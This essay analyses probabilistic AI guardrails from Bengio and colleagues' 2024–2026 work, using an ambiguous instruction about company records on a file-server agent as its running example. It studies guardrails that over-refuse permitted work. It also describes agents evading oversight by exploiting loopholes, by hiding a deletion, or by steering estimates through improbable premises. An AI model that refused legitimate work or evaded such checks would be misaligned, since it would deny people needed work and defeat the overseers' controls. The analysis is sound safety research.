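Bengio and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but the game suggests a reason. With α near 1, the guardrail relies on one or a few vectors, which are often wrong. If all of an arm's features add to its reward, a wrong vector can only make the arm look less rewarding, and so safer, than it is. If none of them do, a wrong vector can only make the arm look more dangerous. The guardrail therefore tends to overestimate the danger of safe arms and underestimate the danger of dangerous ones. The same could happen on a file server, where a guardrail might overestimate the harm of a thousand routine file moves and underestimate the harm of the one deletion that destroys a contract.

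### A known definition of harm

Every theory in the game defines an explosion as a reward above E, so the reward vector is hidden but the definition of harm is not. The true vector is always among the candidates, and the designers know its prior weight exactly. The experiment therefore tests the decision rule, not uncertainty about wording.

The difference affects how far the results generalize. Two vectors that predict the same rewards also predict the same explosions, so confusing them does no damage, but confusing the manager's reading with the lawyer's can. Every pull in the bandit also gives some evidence against the wrong vectors, while wrong readings may survive indefinitely. This suggests that over-refusal caused by wording would last longer than any excess caution in the bandit.

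However, a uniform prior over 1,024 theories is a harsh test. A guardrail with five possible readings, one much likelier than the rest, could keep the intended one at a far higher α. So the experiment shows that a worst-case rule can refuse nearly everything, but not how often it would do so with an ambiguous harm description. To test that, the experiment would also have to hide the definition of an explosion. For example, the guardrail could be unsure whether rewards above 4 or only those above 6 count as harmful, and never see which ones did.

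### A mentor who shows what is harmless

The harm bounds only protect against underestimating harm, so a guardrail that put the probability of harm at 1 for every action would never violate Proposition 4.5. Bengio and colleagues therefore list overcaution first among their open problems and ask whether there is a way to limit how much it hampers the agent. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, but do not work out the details.

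The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an idealised agent that pursues reward but assumes the worst. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β of the total, say 95%. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

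The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses the action if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

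Suppose nobody has ever deleted a duplicate invoice. One model of the world matches the true one, except that it predicts all reward will stop forever after the first deletion. No past observation can count against this model. While it stays among the top models, the agent won't delete a duplicate on its own. But if the mentor deletes one and rewards continue, that refutes the model, and the agent has one less reason to hold back.

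Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers couldn't have described. These results show that pessimism need not make an agent useless, at least in the long run and with unlimited computing power.

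The mentor helps less directly when a sentence is ambiguous. Deleting a duplicate has no visible bad effect even if the lawyer's reading is the intended one, so continued rewards don't refute that reading. The evidence comes from what the mentor chooses to do. Suppose the mentor is a records clerk who would delete a given duplicate with probability 0.9 if the manager's reading were intended, and with probability 0.05, by mistake, if the lawyer's were. One deletion then multiplies the odds in favour of the manager's reading by 18. If the odds started at 19 to 1, they become 342 to 1, and the weight of the lawyer's reading falls from 0.05 to about 0.003. A guardrail with α at 0.004 would drop that reading and start allowing deletions.

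### What the mentor costs

The same calculation shows the risk. If the lawyer's reading was the intended one, a single slip by the clerk has removed it from the shortlist. Cohen and Hutter's safety result likewise prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it, and only if it has never happened before. Once the mentor has erased a contract by accident, the theorem no longer protects against another erasure. An overcautious mentor causes the opposite problem, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything that the mentor would never do. A clerk who keeps every copy out of habit would teach the guardrail to refuse too often.

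The required pessimism can be extreme. The upper bound on the probability of causing an unprecedented event is (1 − β) divided by the prior weight of the model in which that event ends all reward. If this weight is 0.0001, limiting the risk to at most 5% requires a β of 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter also suggest an initial period of data collection, but the mentor must do the agent's job during that time. They give no limit on how long the agent needs to catch up with the mentor, and their agent can be computed in practice only with very simple models.

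Later work relaxes some of these demands. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) allows for a mentor who makes mistakes, and aims for an agent that eventually avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The agent is still judged against the mentor, so a careless mentor sets a low standard. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a Bayesian agent can have several mentors. It lets one of them take over when its estimate of future reward falls too low, and also at random, less and less often over time. The agent is meant never to do anything that all the mentors would avoid, but it could still do something that only the most careless mentor would do.

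*Learning When Not to Learn*, a 2026 bandit paper, notes that a mentor may also be unavailable. Its agent can instead abstain and receive a reward of zero. For the file-server agent, abstaining would be the same as having the deletion blocked.

### Experiments since 2024

No test of the same guardrail appears to have been published since the bandit experiment, but some related methods have been tested. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also plans for the worst case over a set of plausible models. The set contains the models whose predictions lie within a certain distance of a central estimate, and that distance grows with the uncertainty at each point. The paper reports that combining cautious starting policies of this kind with learning during use was effective in its experiments. As in the bandit experiment, the uncertainty is about how the environment behaves.

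*DreamGuard* (2026) is closer to a guardrail for the file-server agent. It uses a learned world model to warn of danger before a tool-using agent acts. On the SafetyDrift benchmark, it scored 96.3% for intervening before the first hazardous action. In a separate trial with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it caught more unsafe actions, and the paper reports no collapse in performance on harmless tasks. This trade-off is more encouraging than the bandit's at low α. But *DreamGuard* accumulates signs of risk over a sequence of steps rather than taking the worst case over a posterior, so its results can't show that the 2024 guardrail works.

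A theoretical result in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) helps explain when caution sacrifices a lot of usefulness. An agent scores each action by its usefulness minus a penalty, which equals an overseer's warning signal times a factor λ. A baseline action, such as doing nothing, is assumed safe and gets no penalty. Setting λ to B/κ is enough to prevent all harmful choices, where B is the most usefulness that any action can gain over the baseline and κ is the weakest warning that a harmful action receives.

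Suppose B is 10. If every harmful deletion gets a warning of at least 2, a λ of 5 is enough, and a mistaken warning of 0.15 about a harmless deletion lowers its score by only 0.75 points. If some harmful deletions get a warning of only 0.1, λ must be 100, and the same mistake lowers the score by 15 points, more than any action can gain. The agent then refuses the harmless deletion too. A guardrail that can't determine which reading of "destroy" the writer intended may well give harmful deletions such weak warnings.

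## The 2025 Scientist AI proposal: checking every plausible interpretation

In the 2024 harm bound, the interpretation of a harm description is part of a theory. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the search for interpretations a separate step before any estimate of harm. Their paper is a research plan for the Scientist AI. It contains no equations and describes the guardrail in about two pages. They argue that a foolproof safety specification could require listing an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, so the guardrail has to work with an imperfect text and all of its plausible interpretations.

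### From readings to a verdict

A Scientist AI has a theory generator, which proposes explanations for the data, and an inference machine, which uses them to estimate how probable a statement is. When another AI proposes an action, the theory generator produces a distribution over plausible interpretations of the safety specification. The inference machine then estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them. The guardrail rejects the action if this probability is above a threshold.

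For "Do not destroy company records", the generator might return the manager's and the lawyer's readings. Deleting a duplicate certainly violates the lawyer's reading, so the estimate is 1 and the guardrail rejects the deletion. A reading's weight affects only whether it gets onto the list.

This is neither the averaging rule nor the worst-case rule. In the earlier notation, with the maximum taken over the plausible readings, the inference machine estimates

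Σ_s P(s | a, D) × max_r h_r(s)

This rule adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that count as harm on at least one plausible reading. For the manager and the lawyer, it gives the same result as the worst-case rule, because whatever violates the manager's reading also violates the lawyer's. The two rules give different results when each reading forbids something the other allows. Suppose "records" could mean the accounts or signed contracts, with equal weights, and the agent proposes to convert an old folder to a new file format. The conversion has a 4% chance of ruining a ledger and a 3% chance of ruining a contract, but it never ruins both.

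| Calculation | Where the paper describes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over readings | Safety advantages of Bayesian methods | 0.035 |
| Highest value on any reading | Discussion of badly specified goals | 0.04 |
| Chance of violating at least one reading | The steps of the guardrail | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 0.05, only the last calculation blocks the conversion. Bengio and colleagues cross-reference the three passages as if they described the same method, but anyone who builds the guardrail will have to choose one of the three.

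### Who decides what is reasonable

Shortly before listing these steps, Bengio and colleagues write that the guardrail raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if harm is plausible "under any reasonable interpretation of safety goals". Here "any" means that one interpretation is enough, rather than that all must agree, because the steps use the phrase "at least one".

The interpretation trigger can fire even when the average probability of harm is far below the threshold. Suppose the backup is known to work, so deleting a duplicate is harmless on the manager's reading, while the lawyer's reading, on which deletion is certainly harmful, has a weight of 0.005. The average is then 0.005, below the threshold of 0.01, but the guardrail still raises a warning if the lawyer's reading counts as reasonable. The average rarely exceeds the threshold without the interpretation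 trigger also firing. An average over reasonable readings can exceed 0.01 only if the probability of harm exceeds 0.01 on at least one of them, and the trigger fires in that case if 1% is enough to make harm "plausible". Whether the guardrail raises a warning therefore depends almost entirely on how "reasonable" and "plausible" are defined.

The paper defines neither word. It also uses "sufficiently plausible" and cites the 2024 bound, but gives no counterpart to that bound's cutoff α. It does not appoint a person or a panel to judge readings. In the design as described, a reading's plausibility has to come from the posterior, so a reading qualifies if it is short to write down and explains the data well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language for describing theories is an important open question. This choice could matter a great deal for readings, since a meaning that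 takes few bits in one language may take many in another.

Even a perfect posterior would give only the probability that the writer intended a reading, whereas a reading is reasonable in the ordinary sense if a sensible person could defend it. The lawyer's reading might hold up in court although almost nobody who writes such an instruction intends it. A guardrail that keeps only probable readings would drop it, even if it is defensible.

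People still write the specification and set the threshold, and Bengio said in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that defining right and wrong should be a social choice. But what a text forbids depends on its interpretation, and the 2025 design leaves most of the interpreting to the theory generator.

The generator can miss a reading. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where some peaks may stay undiscovered unless the searcher visits every spot. They propose giving the system all existing human theories, so that it at least doesn't overlook one somebody has already proposed. For a harm description, the equivalent would be supplying legal commentaries, court decisions and staff manuals. As with the 2024 shortlist, a wider search also lets in more strained readings.

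LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, describes a later version as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". Such an estimator could give a low weight to a far-fetched interpretation, but could not account for one that the generator never proposed.

### Turning words into statements

An ordinary language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is, which is a poor measure of whether a sentence is true. "The invoice is gone" and "the invoice no longer exists" describe the same event, but the model divides probability between them because they are alternative continuations of a text. A popular falsehood may also be a very likely continuation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also distinguishes the probability of a claim from the probability of its wording.

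Bengio and colleagues want to train a model to translate a sequence of words into a probability distribution over sequences of logical statements, each written as a natural-language sentence, and to translate back. The probabilities of statements can be multiplied along a chain of reasoning. If the chance that the backup failed is 0.01, and the chance that the duplicate is the only copy left if it did is 0.9, the chance of both is 0.009. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in these sentences would give a number that depends on the phrasing.

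Applied to the instruction about company records, the translation might look like this:

- with probability 0.8, "After the action, someone can still recover the information in every company record";
- with probability 0.2, "After the action, every stored copy of every company record still exists".

The new statements are more precise than "Do not destroy company records", and they separate the manager's reading from the lawyer's. But both contain "company record", so it is still unclear whether the half-finished draft invoice counts as one. "Can still recover" also adds a new ambiguity, because it doesn't specify whether a recovery that takes a specialist three weeks is good enough. A second round of translation could split these statements further, but it would also produce sentences, which could also be ambiguous. The process can stop when the remaining ambiguity makes no difference to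 the action at hand. For a signed invoice with a working backup, one round may be enough.

So the translation removes some ambiguity and leaves the rest in the new statements. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it removes all of it, since their stated purpose is to get probabilities of truth instead of probabilities of words. Their design also allows statements in a formal language, which would make the grammar exact, but someone would still have to decide which files on the server count as records.

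*PL-Guard* (2026), a working guardrail that reasons with probabilistic logic, has this problem. It defines each of its predicates in an ordinary sentence. The definition of "request_actionable_real_world_harm", for example, covers requests for practical help with "harm or wrongdoing rather than benign explanation". Somebody or something still has to judge where benign explanation ends, however exact the logic that combines the predicates.

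The guardrail can account for the remaining ambiguity only if the system represents it. Bengio's slides *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (2025) assign a random variable to every natural-language statement that makes a claim about the world. If the system gives "every stored copy still exists" one variable with one fixed meaning, the distribution no longer includes uncertainty about "stored". The guardrail could then be confident about a sentence that it and its users understand differently. When asked after his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the related risk that the meanings of these variables might drift during training. He thought he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out, and he proposed tests that compare the variables' meanings with those an ordinary language model would give. These tests would detect a meaning that had drifted,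 but not an ambiguity that both systems resolve in the same wrong way.

### What could be built soon, and what could not

The translation belongs to the short-term plan, in which Bengio and colleagues adapt an existing language model. They would fine-tune it to generate short explanations that reduce the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful. The method, which they developed for automated red-teaming (the search for prompts that make a model misbehave), uses generative flow networks, which sample candidates in proportion to a score. This suits the search for readings because sampling in proportion to weight would return the lawyer's reading in about one case out of five, whereas a search for the single best reading would return the manager's every time.

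They concede that such a guardrail would not be perfectly reliable. One reason is that its probability estimates may be inconsistent with each other. In the invoice example, averaging over the two readings gave a harm probability of 0.208. If the model's direct estimate is 0.05, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the deletion based on the direct estimate but block it based on the average. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which examines frontier models for this kind of consistency, cites earlier findings that language models' probability judgments break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to one.

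LawZero is still pursuing the short-term idea. Its immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models as a guardrail, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

In the long-term plan, the developers train the whole system from scratch. The theory generator produces synthetic examples, and the inference machine learns from them to approximate the correct Bayesian probabilities, more closely as computing power increases. Because the system doesn't learn by imitating people, it avoids the risk of picking up human goals that way. This training helps less with ambiguous wording, because synthetic examples contain no new evidence about the person who wrote the instruction. More computing power would make the weight of the lawyer's reading more accurate without bringing it any nearer to 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues say more generally that reducing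 the uncertainty expressed by the probabilities takes more or better data.

The long-term design has a natural place for such data. It distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true" and treats the author's intentions as one of the hidden causes of the text. An instruction is also something someone wrote, so the system could infer its intended reading from that person's other emails or past objections. The paper doesn't apply this idea to harm descriptions.

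### Loopholes closed and work refused

Checking several readings is most valuable against an agent that searches for loopholes. Bengio and colleagues warn that a capable planner can amplify a small ambiguity in a safety instruction, much as a company with enough lawyers finds legal ways around a tax law. Suppose the file-server agent must free up disk space. It could move old contracts to a temporary folder that the server empties every night. A guardrail that had settled on the narrow reading, "the agent itself must not delete anything", would allow this. A guardrail that also checks the broader reading, "the agent must not cause a record to be lost", would block it, even if nobody had foreseen the trick.

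This protection requires the guardrail to understand the plan's consequences, so Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

The same rule can stop useful work. A strained reading of the harm description might treat moving a file as destroying the record of its old location. Under the 2024 bound, that reading could stop an agent from tidying files, but a high enough α would exclude it. The 2025 paper gives no such cutoff, so if the reading is on the list, the agent can't move any files, however strongly the other readings favour letting it work.

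Some descriptions leave the agent with no permitted action. "Keep customer records safe" could mean that nobody may delete them or that nobody may leave them exposed. If the agent finds ten-year-old customer files on an unprotected drive that it can't secure, deleting them violates the first reading and leaving them there violates the second. Bengio and colleagues write that when some interpretations suggest harm, the guardrail "can point towards the safest option". They don't explain how to compare options when each is harmful on a different reading. Averaging could compare them using the readings' weights, but the interpretation trigger rejects both.

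The paper's abstract calls for alternatives that are "safer, yet still useful", but the paper doesn't measure usefulness. It does propose fallbacks. After a rejection, a simpler AI with guaranteed narrower bounds could take over, or the system could refer the case to a person. Since the guardrail raises a warning that "can be used" to block the action, a company could also send a question to the records department when an action is harmful only under a strained reading, and block the action only when harm is probable. This would reduce usefulness much less than a veto, provided the questions are rare enough for people to read them.

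Bengio and colleagues also recommend a more conservative threshold when the inference machine's estimate is uncertain, which adds to the refusals. An action with an estimated harm probability of 0.04 might then be refused even though the limit is 0.05, because the true probability could be 0.06. More computing power can shrink this safety margin, but not the caution that comes from ambiguous wording in the harm description.

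Some over-refusal would remain even if everyone agreed on what a harm description meant. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some precisely defined policies, no algorithm can decide every case, and any guardrail that blocks all of a language model's forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof assumes that the model can produce any finite string, and "infinitely many" could still be a tiny share of what people ask for. The proof does not support the interpretation trigger, whose extra refusals come from readings the writer never intended.

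### Scenarios with almost no probability

The inference machine estimates how probable Y is given X, which is the ratio

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X is impossible, both numbers are zero and the ratio has no definite value. Training doesn't settle the value, because a network that outputs 0 satisfies the training objective as well as one that outputs 1. Bengio and colleagues connect this to the principle of explosion in logic, by which anything follows from a contradiction. They worry that a system free to choose its answer could use that freedom to influence events, so they want the guardrail to reject impossible premises.

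When a premise is very unlikely, a tiny numerical error can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose X has a probability of one in a billion, and X together with harm has a probability of one in ten billion. The risk given X is then 10%. If the network underestimates the second probability by one in ten billion, the estimated risk falls to zero. When a user's request conflicts with a safety rule, a capable AI might find a convoluted scenario in which such an error works in its favour. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest also rejecting queries whose premise has a probability below a small threshold, especially if harm could result.

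The Scientist AI proposal doesn't specify how small a premise's probability must be for the guardrail to refuse a request. That limit would be hard to choose because any detailed description is improbable. A premise with twenty independent details, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million even if nothing about it is odd. A guardrail that applied one fixed limit to every premise would therefore refuse the most detailed requests first.

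The warning also applies to interpretations of the harm description, though the paper doesn't make this connection. If the data show that an interpretation is almost certainly wrong, estimating harm under it means conditioning on a premise with almost no probability, and the inference machine's estimate could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate from any interpretation, however improbable, could then block an action because of a numerical error.

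## The 2026 LawZero predictor: ambiguity kept as posterior uncertainty

In the 2025 plan, a generator lists interpretations of the harm description, and the guardrail checks an action against all of them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues drop the list. Their system, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. The guardrail queries the Predictor with a single statement, such as "The agent destroyed a company record", so the probability has to include any uncertainty about what "destroyed" means.

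### Who said it, and whether it is true

The Predictor learns from two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records only that a particular person or body said something, along with the source, venue and date. Most ordinary text is treated as communication acts. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset records as fact only that the FAQ made this claim. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, and the Predictor can give it a very low probability because it fits badly with the other data.

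On the file server, an email from the legal department that reads "The agent destroyed a record" enters the dataset as an email, and whether the agent destroyed a record is a separate variable that nobody observes. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might account for each data point. When a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among these statements. Otherwise, the system might learn only what the legal department tends to write, which depends on whether anyone there noticed the deletion.

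An instruction such as "Do not destroy company records", however, is neither true nor false. It enters the dataset as the fact that the head of IT wrote those words, so the requirement to add a truth variable doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable, so the system can only infer the probability that the head of IT meant a particular thing. The Explainer could propose "The head of IT wanted every copy kept" as a latent statement, but the design doesn't require it to. The designers must also turn the instruction into a statement H that can be true or false, which may introduce a new ambiguity.

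### Semantic coverage

Bengio and colleagues need a property they call semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a given family of queries if it never confidently rules out what the writer meant, unless that conclusion follows deductively from the data. Any remaining ambiguity should then appear as uncertainty in the Predictor's answers.

Suppose the Predictor has complete information about what happened on the server, where the agent erased one of two identical invoices and left the other intact. If someone asks whether the agent destroyed a company record, the only uncertainty left is about what the words mean. With weights of 0.8 for the manager's reading and 0.2 for the lawyer's, the Predictor should answer 0.2. An answer of 0.001 gives the lawyer's reading almost no weight, and if the writer meant that reading, the Predictor lacks coverage.

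The exception for deductive evidence hardly ever applies to what people mean. In the paper, data settle a statement deductively only if they make its probability exactly 0 or 1. Even a memo in which the head of IT defines "destroy" is a communication act and could contain a mistake. Taken literally, the paper's definition therefore never lets the Predictor confidently exclude the intended reading of a human instruction. Since the Predictor doesn't know which reading is intended, it has to keep every reading that might be the intended one.

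The definition gives no number for "confidently", so it is unclear how much probability a reading needs. The paper does give a number for a related property, epistemic caution, which compares the Predictor with the exact posterior. At a level of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability below 0.05 when the posterior gives it more than 0.1, or if it makes the corresponding mistake near 1. But a Predictor can pass this test and still lack coverage. If the posterior gives the lawyer's reading a probability of only 0.001, a Predictor that gives the same figure passes, even though it has almost ruled out what the writer meant.

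Under the 2024 bound, a reading with enough prior weight would probably stay on the shortlist, and the designers could calculate how low the cutoff had to be. Semantic coverage specifies the desired result but includes no comparable condition on the prior.

### What fixes a statement's meaning

The weights of the readings come from what Bengio and colleagues call semantic anchoring. The system learns what a latent statement means from all the records the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, entailments, contradictions, measurements and the claims of many authors. For "The agent destroyed a company record", a French version of the retention policy that forbids destroying "any copy" would support the lawyer's reading. A court ruling that a firm had destroyed no records because it could still produce the originals would support the manager's reading.

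Unlike backup logs, such evidence can separate the two readings, and the 2024 paper did not discuss it.

The argument that anchoring leads to the right meaning is about compression: a reading with a longer description has to make up for its lower prior by predicting the data better. For two readings whose descriptions take L₁ and L₂ bits, the balance is

log₂ [P(r₁ | D) / P(r₂ | D)] = (L₂ − L₁) + log₂ [P(D | r₁) / P(D | r₂)]

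Suppose a Predictor had learned that "destroyed" means what the manager thinks it means, except for deletions made in the archive at night. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the prior odds of this meaning relative to the plain one are about one to a million. Each report that uses "destroyed" for a night-time deletion in the archive lowers the odds further. Bengio and colleagues expect any divergent hidden meaning to be penalized in this way, and the argument is convincing for contrived meanings.

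The lawyer's reading is not contrived, though. People use both meanings, and both take about the same number of bits to describe. The description-length penalty therefore does little to separate them, and their weights depend on which meaning better predicts what people write.

### Common usage and the designers' meaning

Imagine a thousand texts about destroyed records, of which 900 use the manager's sense and 100 the lawyer's. Let each text be sixteen times less probable under the wrong sense, which costs 4 bits. Suppose also that it takes 50 bits to add the second sense to the system's model of the language, and 30 more to add the rule that legal departments use one sense and everyone else the other. The extra cost of each model, compared with a perfect fit that needs no second sense, is then:

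| Model of the word "destroy" | Bits for the model | Bits for the texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the manager's sense | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Two senses, with no clue to which applies | 50 | about 380 | about 430 |
| Two senses, chosen by the author's department | 80 | 0 | 80 |

If the system doesn't know who wrote the texts, the first model is favored by about 30 bits, or odds of more than a billion to one. Compression then leads the system to confidently misread anyone who meant the lawyer's sense. Knowing who wrote the texts corrects this immediately. A larger collection would also correct it, because after about 2,700 texts in the same proportions, including the second sense saves more bits than it takes to describe. The source information attached to communication acts therefore helps determine what a text means as well as who is reliable.

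Compression can keep a rare sense, not just the most common one, especially if the data show who uses it. But it favours whatever best predicts human-written text, so the designers' private meaning matters only as far as that text reflects it. The favoured sense will match theirs if they use words as most people do, but if their company has its own definition that appears in three memos, anchoring across millions of other documents may favour a different sense.

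Factual syntax adds a difficulty because a statement written in it has no author. Suppose a manager and a lawyer describe the same deletion. The manager reports that the agent destroyed no record, and the lawyer reports that it destroyed one. The system has one variable for "The agent destroyed a company record". Unless it adds variables for what each person means, it has to treat one report as mistaken, and more accurate data about the deletion won't help. The designers could avoid this by naming the author in H, as in "The agent destroyed a record, in the sense that the head of IT meant on 3 March". Estimating the probability of that statement requires a model of the author, which is a separate research problem.

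Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, show why the author matters so much. They model a speaker who has a meaning M in mind and produces an utterance U in a context C, and they divide the uncertainty that the wording leaves into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here H(M | U) denotes entropy, a measure of uncertainty, not the harm event. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when the context is fully known. The second is the uncertainty that the context resolves but the utterance alone cannot. Cheng and Cotterell prove an upper limit on how often any system, even a perfect learner trained on infinite data, can recover the intended meaning from the utterance alone. In the simplest case, if the wording leaves two possible meanings with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best guess is right 80%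 of the time, and more training on wording cannot improve it.

Their context includes the speaker's identity and the earlier conversation, and Bengio and colleagues' records already supply some of this by including authors and dates. The limit also concerns systems that must pick one meaning, whereas semantic coverage only requires the Predictor to keep the intended meaning among its candidates. If anything, the result supports keeping the ambiguity, since training on more text can't be relied on to remove it.

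A smaller experiment, *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), tests whether models can tell apart the meanings of words like "must" and "may". For example, "The file must be deleted" can express an obligation or a conclusion that someone has drawn because the file is nowhere to be found. Adding the preceding context raised accuracy at recognising "must" as a conclusion from 26% to 75% for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and from 58% to 77% for Pythia, another small model. But with context, a third model, RoBERTa, became slightly worse at recognising "may" as permission or ability, falling from 72% to 67%. All three are far weaker than current systems, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about a future Predictor.

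### One probability for the guardrail

The guardrail compares two futures, one in which the system releases an output and one in which it withholds it. For each, the Predictor estimates the probability of H, and the guardrail converts it into log-odds, logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. With *c* for the context of use, the rise in log-odds is

Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)}

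where Q is the Predictor's estimate. The guardrail withholds the output if Δ is at least θ, the log-odds trigger. Bengio and colleagues call this trigger α, the letter that stands for the plausibility cutoff in the 2024 bound.

LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work. It also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this figure would cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful, so the system gives no prediction. LawZero doesn't give the probability of harm if the system gives no answer. If that probability were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7.

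Q(H | c, release) is a single number. When several readings are possible, the law of total probability makes it the weighted average of the probability of harm under each reading. The rule does not separately test how high that probability is under any one reading, unlike the worst-case rule of 2024 and the 2025 check for at least one violated interpretation.

In the duplicate invoice example, the deletion is the output that the guardrail must decide whether to release. As before, the probability of harm is 0.01 on the manager's reading and 1 on the lawyer's, or 0.208 on average. If the probability that a record gets destroyed is still 0.001 on either reading when the agent does nothing, then Δ is about 5.6. On the manager's reading alone, it would be 2.3. With θ at 3, the guardrail withholds the deletion, but it would release it if it considered only the manager's reading.

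Bengio and colleagues write that a covered hazardous reading "raises Δrel toward withholding on its own", where Δrel is their symbol for Δ. In the example, the lawyer's reading raises Δ without anyone having to list it or set a separate rule for it. But it needs a weight of almost 1% to push Δ past the trigger. Below that weight, averaging over the readings leaves Δ under the trigger despite the hazard, and semantic coverage doesn't guarantee that the reading gets enough weight.

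Uncertainty about meaning doesn't always make the estimate more cautious. The estimate is more cautious than one based only on the manager's lenient reading, but less cautious than one based only on the lawyer's strict reading. If the lawyer's reading is the intended one, the correct probability of harm is 1, and the weight on the manager's reading lowers the estimate to 0.208.

Two details affect how much a rare reading counts. The Predictor can improve its answer by averaging over a few sets of latent statements that the Explainer suggests. If it draws ten sets and the lawyer's reading has a weight of 0.01, that reading is absent from all ten about 90% of the time. When it does appear, it has at least ten times its proper weight. The guardrail might then allow a deletion on one attempt and block it on the next. The paper also clips probabilities to a range from ε to 1 − ε before taking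 log-odds, to avoid infinite values. If both probabilities of harm lie below ε, Δ is zero, so ε can act as an unintended plausibility cutoff.

### When H may already have happened

Because Δ is a comparison, it also depends on how probable H is if the system withholds the output. Suppose an administrator overrides the guardrail and deletes one duplicate through the agent. If H means "the agent has destroyed a company record", H is now permanently true under the lawyer's reading. For the next duplicate, the probability of H is about 0.201 if the agent does nothing and 0.208 if it deletes the file. Δ is 0.04, so the guardrail allows this deletion and all similar ones, even though the lawyer's reading still has a weight of 0.2. Designers can prevent this by defining H separately for each action, as in "this deletion destroyed a company record".

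The comparison can also make the guardrail more useful. Under the 2025 check for any violated interpretation, an agent that found old customer files on an unprotected drive had no permitted option, because one reading of "Keep customer records safe" forbids deleting the files and another forbids leaving them exposed. If the first reading has a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7, deleting the files lowers the probability of H from 0.7 to 0.3, so Δ is zero and the agent may proceed.

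If the weights are reversed, deletion raises the probability of H from 0.3 to 0.7, but Δ is only 1.7. A guardrail with θ at 3 allows the deletion, although the agent would probably be breaking the instruction. The same guardrail would block an action that raised the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.3%. A limit on the rise in log-odds is strict when harm is otherwise very unlikely and lenient when it is already likely.

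Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the safe choice because nothing happens afterwards. They acknowledge that a different threshold needs its own analysis where withholding is itself risky, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. Silence is often a safe default for a system that answers questions, but for an agent that manages files, the safe default may depend on which reading of the harm description is correct.

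### What the paper leaves to assumption

Bengio and colleagues assume that the trained Predictor will have semantic coverage, and they argue for this only informally. They point to the language skills of existing models, to anchoring, and to the way sentences get their meaning from their parts, which should help the Predictor with sentences it has never seen. They concede that skill with language doesn't ensure that a latent statement refers to what people intend. The evidence from existing models is also indirect, because the Predictor doesn't start from a pre-trained language model. It would have to acquire the same skills from the sorted records, which they argue is possible in principle but don't demonstrate.

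The promise of accuracy covers only claims with a determinate truth value. In the paper's scheme, "Red is the best color" has no such value, so it is rewritten as a statement about who said it or who prefers red. A harm description may have a milder form of this problem. Suppose an agent deletes a half-finished draft. If no fact settles whether the draft is a record, "The agent destroyed a company record" has no determinate truth value.

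The designers could replace it with "The legal department will say that the agent destroyed a record". That claim is determinate, but it again concerns reported harm, so an agent could evade it by hiding the deletion. They could instead define "record" exactly, but the definition would miss some cases. The paper adds context to a sentence until it is true or false, which works well for "Hello!" but less well for "harm".

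Choosing H is a normative decision that Bengio and colleagues say people should make, and their paper does not try to resolve it. They note that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In their view, H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, and the Predictor never receives it as a goal. This reduces one danger, since the Predictor has no reason to search for loopholes in H. But the AI agents that the guardrail supervises may have reason to, so the quality of H matters as much as before for guarding against them.

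### Many errors from one misreading

The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit, compared with never releasing anything. The probability of ending up with one is at most

C_bad × R_shell

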